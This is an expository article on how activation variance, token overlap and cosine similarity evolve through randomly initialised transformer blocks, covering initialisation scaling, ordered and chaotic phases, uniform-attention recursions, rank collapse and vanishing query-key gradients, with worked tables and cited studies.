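# Signal propagation in transformers with random weights: how activation variance evolves layer by layer at initialisation

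## Random weights, activation variance and the quantities the analyses track

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, patches of an image) as a sequence of vectors and revises those vectors in a long stack of near-identical blocks. Most large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's weights from starting values, each usually drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. This draw is called the *initialisation*. A newly initialised network computes nothing useful, but it is unusually easy to describe because probability theory predicts how large its internal vectors, the activations, will be after each block.

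Researchers call this kind of calculation signal propagation. They use it to study *trainability*, which is whether gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss (the error measure), can reach a low loss from a given initialisation in a normal training run. If activations grow a millionfold through the network, or if every token ends up with the same vector, training may never start reducing the loss. Almost every step of the calculation replaces a random sum with its expected value. This is usually safe but sometimes badly wrong, and many of the differences between published analyses come from which sums they replace.

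### The transformer block

The embedding, a lookup table, maps each of the n tokens in a sequence to a vector of d numbers, where d is the network's width. Each of the network's L blocks adds to this vector twice, first the output of an attention layer and then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small conventional network. The running total for each token is its *residual stream*, and each attention or MLP computation that adds to it is a *residual branch*.

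Attention is the only part of the block in which tokens affect one another. Three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn the vector x_s of the token at position s into a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens s and t is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by √d:

a_st = (W_Q x_s) · (W_K x_t) / √d

The softmax function then converts the n scores of token s into positive weights that sum to one,

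A_st = exp(a_st) / Σ_u exp(a_su),

and the output for token s is the weighted sum Σ_t A_st W_V x_t. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, write the layer in this form. Real transformers run several such computations side by side. Each of these heads has its own matrices, and a further matrix, W_O, maps its result back into the residual stream. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, put the usual number of heads at between 1 and 128.

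The MLP computes W_2 φ(W_1 x_s) for each token separately, where φ is a function applied to each coordinate, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so every vector comes out the same size. (It also applies a learned gain and offset, but these start at one and zero.) It can go in two places. If F is a residual branch, *post-norm* computes LN(x + F(x)) and *pre-norm* computes x + F(LN(x)). The original 2017 transformer was post-norm. Large models have mostly moved to pre-norm because it leaves the residual stream uninterrupted for gradients, although Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, are among those trying to bring post-norm back. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), the analysis behind much of this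 preference, found that post-norm needs a slow, careful start to training because of large gradients near the output.

### One random layer, then fifty

Take one weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, and a vector x that does not depend on it. Coordinate i of the product is y_i = W_i1 x_1 + … + W_id x_d. Suppose the entries of W are independent, with mean zero and variance v. Then y_i has mean zero. Squaring it produces products of pairs of weights, and the product of two different weights averages to zero, so only the squares survive:

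E[y_i²] = v (x_1² + … + x_d²) = v d q,

where q is the squared length of x divided by d. The layer has multiplied the typical squared size of a coordinate by v d. With v = 1 and d = 1,024, a single layer would magnify q a thousandfold. To keep the factor independent of width, the variance has to be v = σ_w²/d, with σ_w² a constant of order one.

Scaling random weights to preserve activation variance goes back to Glorot and Bengio (2010), who investigated why gradient descent did so poorly from random starting weights in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*. They treated the activation function φ as linear, which gives a weight variance of 1/d for layers of width d. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) redid the derivation for ReLU in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, which halves the mean square,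 so the weight variance has to double to 2/d. Current recipes still follow the 1/d rule for most matrices. The recipe in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) makes an exception for the embeddings, whose standard deviation is 0.02 at every width.

Fifty layers multiply q by the factor v d raised to the fiftieth power. If the standard deviation of the weights is 1 per cent too large, q ends up 2.7 times too large, which is harmless. If it is 10 per cent too large, q ends up about 14,000 times too large, and if it is 10 per cent too small, q ends up about 38,000 times too small.

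The same factor scales the gradient. Backpropagation computes gradients from the last layer to the first, multiplying by the transpose of each W, and the transpose of a random matrix stretches vectors as much as the original does. If gradients vanish, the early layers barely change during training, and if they explode, the first few updates destabilise the network.

He and colleagues compared the corrected ReLU variance with the older one, which is half as large, in image classifiers. At 22 layers both networks learned, with the corrected one ahead early on. At 30 layers the network with the older variance stalled completely, and its gradients had nearly vanished. At 14 layers both versions trained, and their error rates were almost identical (33.82 against 33.90 per cent). The experiment is therefore evidence about whether training starts, but hardly any about how well the finished network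 will perform.

Two features of a transformer help keep its activations from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth, as they can in a product of fifty random matrices. Layer normalisation resets the size of the vectors, and the residual stream adds the branch outputs together. When the branches have independent zero-mean weights, the expected dot product between their outputs is zero, so their squared norms add in expectation instead of multiplying. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, also multiplied the initial output weights of every branch by 1/√(2L), which keeps the combined contribution of all 2L branches of order one at any depth.

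Even so, the initial scale matters. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, trained language models with a weight standard deviation of 1/d instead of the standard 1/√d. The smaller weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model of 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one of 1.5 billion. Part of the reason for the smaller gain was the tiny constant ε that the normalisation layer adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. At d = 2,048 the smaller weights give a variance of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, far below the common ε of 10⁻⁵, so the layer no longer scales vectors to q = 1, as the theory nearly always assumes it does. Cutting ε to 10⁻¹² lowered the larger model's loss by roughly 0.038.

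### Squared norm, overlap and cosine similarity

Because layer normalisation controls size, much of what can go wrong in a transformer concerns direction. The analyses therefore track two numbers per layer and the ratio between them. For two different tokens s and t,

q = x_s · x_s / d,  p = x_s · x_t / d,  ρ = p / q.

The *squared norm* q is the activation variance when the coordinates average to zero. The *overlap* p measures how much two token vectors point in the same direction. The *cosine similarity* ρ also measures this but ignores the vectors' lengths, so it is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Independent random embeddings start out almost perpendicular, with p of order 1/√d.

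In a real sequence, each token has its own squared norm and each pair of tokens its own overlap. Giorlandino and Goldt average these over tokens and pairs. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, instead assumes that all tokens share one squared norm q and all pairs share one overlap p. If every token can attend to every other, random layers preserve this symmetry on average, so q and p describe the whole sequence. Layer normalisation maps (q, p) to (1, p/q), which fixes the norm without changing the cosine similarity.

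In a fully connected network one can calculate q from layer to layer without ever mentioning p. Attention rules this out. Suppose a token gives equal weight to all n tokens, so that it receives their plain average. The squared norm of that average, divided by d, is

q/n + (1 − 1/n) p.

With q = 1 and n = 1,000, the average of perpendicular tokens (p = 0) has squared norm 0.001, because they mostly cancel. For tokens with p = 0.5, it is 0.5005. The size of the attention output thus depends almost entirely on how similar the tokens already were, so computing the next q requires the current p. Similarity also matters because at ρ = 1, the endpoint of *rank collapse*, the network can no longer distinguish its tokens.

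### When a random sum settles

Two theorems justify replacing a random sum with a fixed number. The average of N independent draws from one distribution approaches the expected value as N grows (the *law of large numbers*). The remaining error is approximately Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to that of a single draw divided by √N (the *central limit theorem*). Both theorems need the draws to be close to independent, and the central limit theorem in its basic form also needs a finite variance. Both also concern large N, which in a transformer can be the number of coordinates, tokens or heads, and these differ greatly in size.

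Averages over coordinates fluctuate little because d is often in the thousands. For Gaussian coordinates, the measured q typically differs from its expected value by a relative √(2/d), about 4 per cent at d = 1,024. Attention scores are also sums over coordinates, but they stay random however wide the network is, because each score is a sum of d mean-zero terms divided by √d rather than d. The central limit theorem still applies. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) derives that the scores are jointly Gaussian in the infinite-width limit, and that the covariance of two scores is a product of two token overlaps. The attention weights depend on q and p through this covariance.

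The softmax denominator is a sum over n tokens. With independent scores of standard deviation 1 and a sequence of 1,000 tokens, it varies by only about 4 per cent, but large scores can keep it fluctuating even in very long sequences. Individual weights can still differ when the denominator is nearly constant, so the *uniform-attention approximation*, which sets every A_st to 1/n, is a stronger assumption. Alekseev's analysis relies on this approximation.

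Increasing the width does not average out the randomness of the attention weights, because all d coordinates of a head's output share the same weights. Sakai and colleagues proved that, as a result, the output of a single attention layer with a fixed number of heads does not become Gaussian as the width goes to infinity, although it is Gaussian conditional on the scores. *Infinite attention* (2020) had shown that the output does become Gaussian if the number of heads also goes to infinity. With 12 heads, averaging reduces the spread between heads by a factor of only 3.5.

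### Ordered and chaotic phases in fully connected networks

Before the method was used on transformers, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) applied it to fully connected networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. Each layer of these networks multiplies the previous activations by a random matrix, adds a random offset (the bias) and applies a function such as tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The weights have variance σ_w²/d and the biases have variance σ_b². The paper derived a rule for calculating q for a single input from its value in the previous layer, and a corresponding rule for the cosine similarity between two inputs. Both rules closely matched simulations of networks 1,000 units wide. The squared norm settled within about 4 layers, while the similarity took about 20.

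Where the similarity settles depends on how a layer treats two inputs that are already close. On average it multiplies the squared distance between them by

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function, z is a standard Gaussian variable and q has its settled value. If χ₁ is below 1, any two inputs converge as they pass through the layers, until the network responds to all of them alike. This is the *ordered phase*. If χ₁ is above 1, even nearly identical inputs drift apart, which is the *chaotic phase*. Larger weights push a network towards chaos and larger biases push it towards order.

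*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016; ICLR 2017) connected the phases to training. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs decays exponentially over a characteristic depth of ξ = −1/ln χ₁ layers. This depth is about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and grows without limit as χ₁ approaches 1. In the backward pass, each layer multiplies the squared gradient by χ₁, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. Measurements on random networks 240 layers deep and 300 units wide agreed with this.

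They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two image-recognition datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, with σ_w² between 1 and 4. Training worked when the depth was below roughly 6ξ, which is about 57 layers in the example above. This limit did not visibly depend on the dataset, the optimiser or the length of training, and they had no explanation for the factor of six. Very deep networks of this kind can therefore train only near the boundary χ₁ = 1, the *edge of chaos*. They acknowledged that the theory covered only fully connected networks with bounded activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, removed the boundary, and even a rate of 1 per cent limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

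Later work has qualified this picture. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) found that starting at the edge of chaos is necessary for the best trainability but not sufficient, because the extent to which tanh saturates also affects training. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, showed that the boundary moves when the width is finite. In a network of width d, averages over the units fluctuate from layer to layer, so each layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by a random factor. If that factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the mean product over many networks stays at one, but the product in a typical network falls by 1 per cent every two layers. To preserve distances, a typical tanh network therefore needs a σ_w² about 8/d larger than the infinite-width value (for σ_b² = 0.05). In networks of width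 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 8 per cent of its value at the output on the infinite-width boundary, and 83 per cent on the corrected one.

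## The basic calculation: one transformer block with uniform attention

In a fully connected network, one formula describes how the squared norm changes from layer to layer, and another describes how the similarity changes. A transformer block needs a longer calculation because it normalises the token vectors, mixes them, adds the result to the residual stream, and then repeats these steps with an MLP in place of the mixing. Each step is elementary, and together they give two formulas simple enough to iterate in a spreadsheet. Alekseev derives them for the pre-norm block, and Giorlandino and Goldt give an equivalent algorithm that also handles biases and a scale factor on the residual stream.

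The derivation keeps Alekseev's symmetry assumption, so a single q and a single p describe the whole sequence. The value and output matrices have variances σ_V²/d and σ_O²/d. The MLP widens each vector to 4d hidden units and then narrows it again, so W_1 has variance σ_1²/d and W_2 has variance σ_2²/(4d). These four constants only ever appear in two combinations:

c_att = σ_O² σ_V²,  c_mlp = σ_1² σ_2² / 2.

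### Normalisation and attention

The block begins with layer normalisation, which turns the overlap into the cosine similarity:

(q, p) → (1, ρ), with ρ = p/q.

The formula leaves out the subtraction of the mean, which removes only about 1/d of a random vector's squared norm. It also divides each vector by its expected length, whereas the network divides by the actual length. The difference is small at large width unless the tokens have different expected norms to begin with, as the tokens of a real image or sentence usually do.

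Under the uniform-attention approximation, the attention layer then gives every token the same vector, W_O W_V applied to the mean of the normalised tokens. A vector that all tokens share adds as much to the overlap between two tokens as it adds to the squared norm of each. To find the amount, average over W_O, which multiplies the expected squared norm by σ_O², and then over W_V, which multiplies it by σ_V². What remains is the squared norm of the mean token, so the attention output has

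variance = overlap = c_att [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] ≈ c_att ρ.

Averaging over the weight matrices describes a single network well only if d is large, and dropping the (1 − ρ)/n term requires a long sequence.

The number of heads does not affect the variance of the attention output. Under uniform attention, each of the H heads averages the same tokens, and the heads differ only in their value and output matrices. Those matrices are independent, so the variances of the heads' contributions add, and each head contributes 1/H of the total. Alekseev notes that this depends on the output matrix having a variance that scales as 1/d, which is how standard implementations set it.

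### Addition and the MLP

Adding a branch output y to the stream x gives a squared norm of

(x · x + y · y + 2 x · y) / d.

The zero-mean weights again make the expected value of x · y zero, even though the branch took x as its input. The variances therefore add, and so do the overlaps. After the attention layer the stream therefore has

q′ = q + c_att ρ,  p′ = p + c_att ρ,  ρ′ = p′/q′.

In any one network, x · y is not zero. If the stream has q = 1 and the branch output has variance v, the cross term has a standard deviation of 2√(v/d). This is 0.03 for d = 768 and v = 0.19, the variance of the MLP output in the example below. Each token's squared norm therefore differs from its predicted value by a few per cent per block, and only greater width reduces this error.

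The MLP first normalises its input, which maps (q′, p′) to (1, ρ′). W_1 then gives each token 4d hidden values. For any one hidden unit, the values for two tokens are Gaussian with variance σ_1² and correlation ρ′. The Gaussian distribution is exact and doesn't rely on the central limit theorem, because each value is a sum of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients. ReLU halves the mean square and W_2 multiplies it by σ_2², so the MLP adds c_mlp to the squared norm regardless of how similar the tokens are.

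The overlap takes more work. Let u and v be standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, and define f(ρ) as the cosine similarity after ReLU:

f(ρ) = E[φ(u) φ(v)] / E[φ(u)²] = 2 E[φ(u) φ(v)].

At ρ = 0 the variables are independent, and each φ has mean 1/√(2π), so f(0) = 1/π. For other values, a standard identity for Gaussian variables helps: differentiating E[φ(u) φ(v)] with respect to ρ gives E[φ′(u) φ′(v)]. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so this is the probability that u and v are both positive. That probability is (π − arccos ρ)/(2π): a quarter for independent variables, and a half for identical ones. Hence f′(ρ) = (π − arccos ρ)/π, and integrating from zero gives the arc-cosine formula

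f(ρ) = (1/π) [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ (π − arccos ρ)].

Giorlandino and Goldt credit the formula to a 2009 paper by Cho and Saul. The formula's most important property is that f(ρ) exceeds ρ for every ρ below 1. Perpendicular tokens leave the ReLU with a similarity of 0.318, because all the outputs are non-negative and so share a common direction. A similarity of 0.5 becomes 0.609, and 0.9 becomes 0.910. A linear MLP would leave the similarity unchanged.

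The complete update for one pre-norm block is

q → q + c_att ρ + c_mlp,

p → p + c_att ρ + c_mlp f(ρ′).

The MLP step relies on an average over 4d hidden units, the largest number in the block, so it is the safest approximation. The formula also applies f to the average similarity between tokens instead of averaging f over all pairs, whose similarities differ slightly. Since f curves upwards, this underestimates the result. For random embeddings at d = 768, where similarities scatter by about 0.036, the shortfall is only 0.0002. Over many layers, however, a rigorous treatment would have to follow the whole distribution of similarities. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, avoided the problem by making the MLP linear when calculating how token similarity changes with depth. They pointed out that exact formulas exist only for a single ReLU layer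 with Gaussian inputs. The recursion avoids this limitation by treating ρ as a single fixed number within each layer, which again requires large d.

### Twelve blocks at the standard initialisation

A common default draws every weight with a standard deviation of 0.02. Alekseev uses it in a vision transformer (a transformer whose tokens are image patches) with d = 768, replacing the usual GELU activation by ReLU to match the theory. Each weight has variance 0.0004, so σ_O², σ_V² and σ_1² all equal 0.0004 × 768 = 0.307. W_2 has 3,072 inputs, so σ_2² = 1.229. The two constants are

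c_att = 0.307 × 0.307 = 0.094,  c_mlp = 0.307 × 1.229 / 2 = 0.189.

If the tokens start perpendicular, with q = 1 and p = 0, attention adds nothing in the first block because ρ is zero. The MLP adds 0.189 to q and 0.189 × 0.318 = 0.060 to p, so ρ = 0.060/1.189 = 0.051. In the second block, attention adds 0.094 × 0.051 = 0.005 to both q and p, and the MLP adds 0.189 to q and 0.065 to p, which brings ρ to 0.094. Repeating the two formulas gives the following values.

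| Block | q after block | p after block | ρ after block | Added to q | Added, as share of q before block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.189 | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.189 | 18.9% |
| 2 | 1.382 | 0.130 | 0.094 | 0.194 | 16.3% |
| 3 | 1.580 | 0.209 | 0.132 | 0.198 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 1.781 | 0.295 | 0.166 | 0.201 | 12.7% |
| 5 | 1.985 | 0.388 | 0.195 | 0.204 | 11.5% |
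| 6 | 2.193 | 0.487 | 0.222 | 0.207 | 10.4% |
| 7 | 2.402 | 0.591 | 0.246 | 0.210 | 9.6% |
| 8 | 2.614 | 0.700 | 0.268 | 0.212 | 8.8% |
| 9 | 2.828 | 0.814 | 0.288 | 0.214 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 3.044 | 0.932 | 0.306 | 0.216 | 7.6% |
| 11 | 3.262 | 1.053 | 0.323 | 0.218 | 7.1% |
| 12 | 3.481 | 1.178 | 0.338 | 0.219 | 6.7% |

The squared norm grows almost linearly. Each block adds at least 0.189, and attention adds up to 0.094 more, with the maximum reached when the tokens are parallel. Alekseev shows that the growth per block approaches the combined maximum of 0.283 in a very deep network, because ρ tends to 1, but it has only reached 0.219 after twelve blocks.

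Because of normalisation, q grows linearly with depth. Without it, the size of a branch's output would be proportional to the size of the stream, and each MLP would multiply q by 1.189 instead of adding 0.189. Noci and colleagues derive similar multiplicative growth for networks without layer normalisation. With these weights, the MLPs alone would bring q to 8 after 12 blocks and to about 30 million after 100. In the pre-norm network, q is between 20 and 30 after 100 blocks.

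Linear growth also means that later blocks change the stream proportionally less. Normalisation gives every branch an input of the same size, so a branch in block 12 produces an output hardly larger than one in block 1, but adds it to a stream with more than three times the squared norm. In a very deep network, block b increases the squared norm by a fraction of roughly 1/b. The same ratio limits gradient growth. Each MLP multiplies the squared gradient by about 1 + c_mlp/q, which falls towards 1 as q rises, so gradients grow as a power of depth rather than exponentially.

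The table also shows that attention adds little to the overlap at first. Of the overlap of 1.18 after twelve blocks, the MLPs contributed 0.96 and attention 0.22. Within a block, attention raises the similarity by approximately c_att ρ(1 − ρ)/q and the MLP by approximately c_mlp (f(ρ) − ρ)/q. Here c_mlp is twice c_att, so the MLP has the larger effect until ρ reaches about 0.46. Beyond that, attention has the larger effect, because f(ρ) − ρ shrinks faster than 1 − ρ as the tokens become closer to parallel.

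### Where the starting size and the 1/n terms matter

Each of Alekseev's images gives n = 196 tokens. In the first block, the dropped term adds 0.094/196 = 0.0005 to both q and p, which raises the similarity after the block from 0.0505 to 0.0510. This change is negligible, and the term matters even less in later blocks, where ρ is far larger than 1/n.

This conclusion depends on the stream starting at q = 1. Some recipes draw the embeddings, like the other weights, with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives q = 0.0004. The branch outputs keep their usual size, because normalisation removes the scale of the stream from their inputs. The 0.0005 term in the first attention layer, negligible at q = 1, is now larger than the stream's initial q and raises the similarity from 0 to 0.55. The MLP then adds 0.189, about 200 times the value of q at that point, and the block ends with ρ = 0.64. The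 simplified recursion, without the 1/n terms, would give 0.32. The approximation therefore requires c_att/n to be small compared with q, which a long sequence alone does not guarantee.

The initial size of the stream matters even when the 1/n terms are negligible. Alekseev starts some calculations from q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, close to the average for the images he uses (CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs). From these values, the first block increases q by 47 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in the table.

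Smaller output weights have the opposite effect. GPT-2's factor of 1/√(2L) on the output weights divides both constants by 24 in a twelve-block network. Starting again from q = 1 and p = 0, the recursion then ends at q = 1.10 and ρ = 0.03, so the token vectors remain nearly perpendicular.

### Checking the uniform weights

The calculation set every attention weight to 1/n, regardless of the attention scores. Noci and colleagues adopted this assumption because expectations of a softmax are hard to compute. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* had made it exactly true by initialising the query and key matrices to zero. Ordinary networks initialise these matrices randomly, so the assumption needs checking.

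Every score has mean zero, even a token's score with itself, because W_Q and W_K are independent. The normalised inputs have squared norm 1, so the variance of a score is σ_Q²σ_K². At the standard initialisation this is 0.307 × 0.307 = 0.094, the same value as c_att, which gives a standard deviation of 0.31. The variance does not depend on the depth or the number of heads. After the softmax, the weights are close to uniform but not equal, with about two thirds of them between 0.70/n and 1.30/n.

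The error in q and p is much smaller than this spread suggests. Giorlandino and Goldt keep the weights general and use only the fact that each row sums to one. After normalisation, their expression for the overlap between the attention outputs of tokens s and s′ becomes

c_att [ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ_t A_st A_s′t],

and setting s′ = s gives the variance. The leading term, c_att ρ, appears whatever the weights are. Uniformity affects only the sum, which equals 1/n for exactly uniform weights. For independent Gaussian scores with variance 0.094, averaging the numerator and the denominator of the softmax separately puts the sum of squared weights at e^0.094/n, or 1.10/n. A 10 per cent error in a term that is itself only 1/n is invisible in the table. The recursion therefore does not need each weight to equal 1/n. It needs every token to spread its attention over many others, so that the sum of squared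 weights is small.

Similarity between tokens makes attention slightly more uniform still. Similar tokens give correlated scores within a row, and the part of the score common to the whole row cancels in the softmax. Only the remaining variance, 0.094(1 − ρ), makes the weights uneven, and it shrinks as the tokens become more alike.

These results don't necessarily hold for wider models. If the standard deviation of the weights stays at 0.02 while d increases, the score variance grows as d². At d = 2,048 the variance is 0.67 and the estimated sum of squared attention weights is about 2/n. At d = 4,096 the variance is 2.7 and the sum is about 15/n, the same as attending equally to one token in fifteen. Setting the standard deviation to 1/√d keeps the score variance at 1 for every width when the inputs are normalised.

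Noci and colleagues proved that the weights converge to 1/n, but in an unusual limit where the dimension of the queries and keys goes to infinity while the token width stays fixed. In real models, the query dimension in each head is d/H, which is smaller than the token width d. Their simulations are more informative. They drew the weights of small networks (d = 30, up to 10 blocks) a thousand times and compared the average squared norm with their formula. The agreement was excellent when the input coordinates had a standard deviation of 1/√d, but worse when they had a standard deviation of 1. By the variance formula, the scores in the first block have a variance of about 0.001 in the first case and 1 in the second. The standard initialisation at d = 768 gives a variance of 0.094, which is between the two.

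Giorlandino and Goldt tested a recursion of the same form for post-norm blocks in a 60-layer network modelled on BERT. They passed short stories through it at the default initialisation, where the scores are small, and measured the average similarity of the tokens after each layer. Averages over 10 random draws and 10 sequences followed the theoretical curves closely. Alekseev tested the pre-norm block, mostly by comparing measured gradients with those calculated from the predicted q. The two matched well on artificial inputs in which all tokens had the same norm and all pairs the same overlap. On real images the norms and overlaps varied widely at the input, contrary to the assumption, but their relative spread shrank from block to block. In the middle and final thirds of a 128-block network, the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measurements.

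## Rank collapse: why attention makes tokens alike, and the effect on gradients

In the pre-norm recursion, attention raised the similarity between tokens slowly because each layer added its output to a residual stream that already held distinct vectors. Without the residual stream, tokens become alike almost at once. Exactly uniform attention gives every token the same output, so a single layer brings any sequence to ρ = 1. Real weights differ a little from 1/n, but Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that tokens still converge extremely fast once they are close enough together.

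### Attention on its own

Their networks consist of attention layers alone, without residual connections or MLPs. To measure how far apart the tokens are, they take the matrix with one token per row, subtract the nearest matrix whose rows are all identical, and compute a norm of what remains. Call this number the spread r. It is zero when all tokens are the same. For a single head with query dimension d_k, one layer changes the spread to at most

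r_new ≤ c r³, with c = 4β/√d_k,

where β is an upper limit on the product of the norms of the query-key and value weights. Over L layers this becomes

√c r_L ≤ (√c r_0)^(3^L).

If √c r_0 is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 7 × 10⁻⁹ after three. The exponent grows exponentially with depth, so the convergence is *doubly exponential*. Multiplying by fixed averaging matrices would shrink the spread by only a constant factor per layer.

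If each token is a common vector plus a deviation of order r, softmax attention reduces the differences between tokens to order r³. Part of the score a_st depends only on s, and it cancels in the softmax because it is the same along the whole row. Another part depends only on t, which alone would give every token the same weights. Only the product of two deviations, of order r², makes one token's weights differ from another's. These differences in weights multiply values that differ by order r, so the outputs differ by order r³.

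The overlap formula from the previous section gives the same cube for random weights. Suppose that normalisation keeps q at 1 between the layers and that the scores are Gaussian with variance v. Averaging the numerator and denominator of the softmax separately puts the sum Σ_t A_st A_s′t at e^(vρ(1−ρ))/n for two different tokens and at e^(v(1−ρ))/n for a token with itself. Perpendicular tokens therefore leave the first layer with a cosine similarity of e^(−v), and in later layers

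1 − ρ_new ≈ v (1 − ρ)³ / (nρ).

At the standard initialisation with d = 768 and n = 196, where v = 0.094, the value of 1 − ρ is 0.09 after one layer, 4 × 10⁻⁷ after two and 3 × 10⁻²³ after three.

The theorem does not cover these first layers. With Gaussian weights of standard deviation 1/√d and d_k = d, β is at least about 0.64d. That makes c about 2.5√d, and the tokens of a new network are much too far apart for √c r_0 to be below 1, as the theorem requires. Dong and colleagues called this condition pessimistic because they saw collapse even when it was far from being met.

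Using several heads does not prevent rank collapse. Expanding the product of L layers with H heads gives a sum over H^L *paths*, each of which uses one head per layer and behaves like a single-head network. When L is large, the output of every path has nearly identical rows, and so does their sum.

### What residual connections and MLPs change

A residual connection lets a path skip a layer. With one head and twelve layers, this gives one path of length zero, twelve of length one and 66 of length two. The path of length zero delivers the input unchanged, and Dong and colleagues argued that such short paths keep real transformers from rank collapse. Their proof shows only that for some settings of the weights, such as value matrices that are all zero, the spread does not shrink with depth. They left a tight lower bound as an open problem, so the proof does not settle what happens with random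 weights.

For MLPs, they multiplied c by the largest factor by which the MLP can stretch a distance. A larger c allows slower convergence but doesn't guarantee it. At initialisation, a ReLU MLP makes tokens more similar, since f(ρ) > ρ.

They also argued that layer normalisation plays no role, because it cannot raise the rank of a matrix. But nearly parallel tokens usually form a full-rank matrix already, so this argument does not rule out normalisation stopping them from converging. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that it can, because pure attention with normalisation has equilibria of every rank from one to full.

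The experiments ran BERT, Albert and XLNet, before and after training, on 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens. Without residual connections, the spread relative to the size of the output fell rapidly in all of them. Keeping the MLPs did not seem to prevent this, although removing the residual connections gives a trained MLP inputs unlike any it saw in training. Dong and colleagues then trained small six-layer transformers on three tasks and measured how well paths of a given length performed alone. Paths of length one reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorising random labels, 0.6 for sorting letters and 0.65 for finding convex hulls, while long paths did little better than guessing.

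### Why query and key gradients vanish

Noci and colleagues asked what similar tokens do to training. Let v_u = W_V x_u be the value of token u and v̄ the mean value. If attention is uniform and the scores of token s change by small amounts δa_su, its output changes by

(1/n) Σ_u δa_su (v_u − v̄).

When all tokens are identical, every v_u equals v̄, so the sum is zero for any change in the scores. Changing the attention weights has no effect, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. W_Q and W_K affect the output only through the scores, so their gradients are exactly zero. The uniform-attention approximation is exact here, because identical tokens have identical scores and the softmax then returns 1/n. The theorem requires tokens of equal length as well as equal direction, and parallel tokens meet both conditions once they are normalised.

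For tokens that are only partly similar, Noci and colleagues derived the expected squared size of the derivatives. They took the coordinates to be Gaussian, with weight variances of 1/d. Writing S for the matrix of attention outputs,

E‖∂S/∂W_V‖² = q d² [1 + ρ(n − 1)],

E‖∂S/∂W_Q‖² = q³ d (n + d)(1 − 1/n)(1 − ρ)²,

and the keys obey the same formula as the queries. The derivative for the values depends on the mean token, which is longer when tokens are similar. The derivative for the queries depends on how keys and values vary together across tokens. Each of them varies in proportion to √(1 − ρ), and squaring their product gives (1 − ρ)². The following values are for q = 1, d = 512 and n = 128.

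| ρ | Squared value gradient, relative to ρ = 0 | Squared query gradient, relative to ρ = 0 | Query gradient ÷ value gradient (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 64.5 | 0.25 | 0.0048 |
| 0.9 | 115 | 0.01 | 0.00011 |
| 0.99 | 127 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

Much of the imbalance appears well before collapse. At ρ = 0.5, the squared size of the query gradient has fallen by only three quarters, but the value gradient has grown 64-fold.

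The query formula also contains q³, while the value formula contains only q, because the token vectors enter the query formula three times, through the query, the key and the value. Noci and colleagues took this as a further reason for layer normalisation, which holds q at 1. Both formulas agreed very well with gradients from automatic differentiation, averaged over 20 random draws. The agreement was closest for small inputs, which keep attention nearly uniform. A separate problem arises in long sequences, where very large scores can make query gradients vanish even for diverse tokens.

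Gradients still reach earlier layers after collapse, because the gradients for the values and for the layer's input do not vanish. If the first layer's tokens are distinct, its queries and keys also receive a gradient, and a few steps of training might separate the tokens for the layers above. Noci and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and tested it by training post-norm transformers 6, 8, 12 and 24 layers deep on German-to-English translation with Adam. When the residual branches were not scaled down, the initial similarity between tokens rose with depth, and the deeper networks had more trouble escaping collapse. This is evidence that collapse can delay or prevent learning, but depth also changes other things that could affect training.

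### How similarity grows with depth, and the 1/√L remedy

To calculate ρ, Noci and colleagues dropped layer normalisation, made the MLP linear and multiplied each branch output by a factor α. Their result follows from tracking two quantities. Let m = q/n + (1 − 1/n)p be the squared norm of the mean token divided by d. Uniform attention adds α²m to both q and p. The difference q − p therefore stays the same, while m grows by a factor of 1 + α². The linear MLP multiplies q and p by the same factor and leaves ρ alone. After L blocks,

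1 − ρ_L = (q_0 − p_0) / [(1 + α²)^L m_0 + (1 − 1/n)(q_0 − p_0)].

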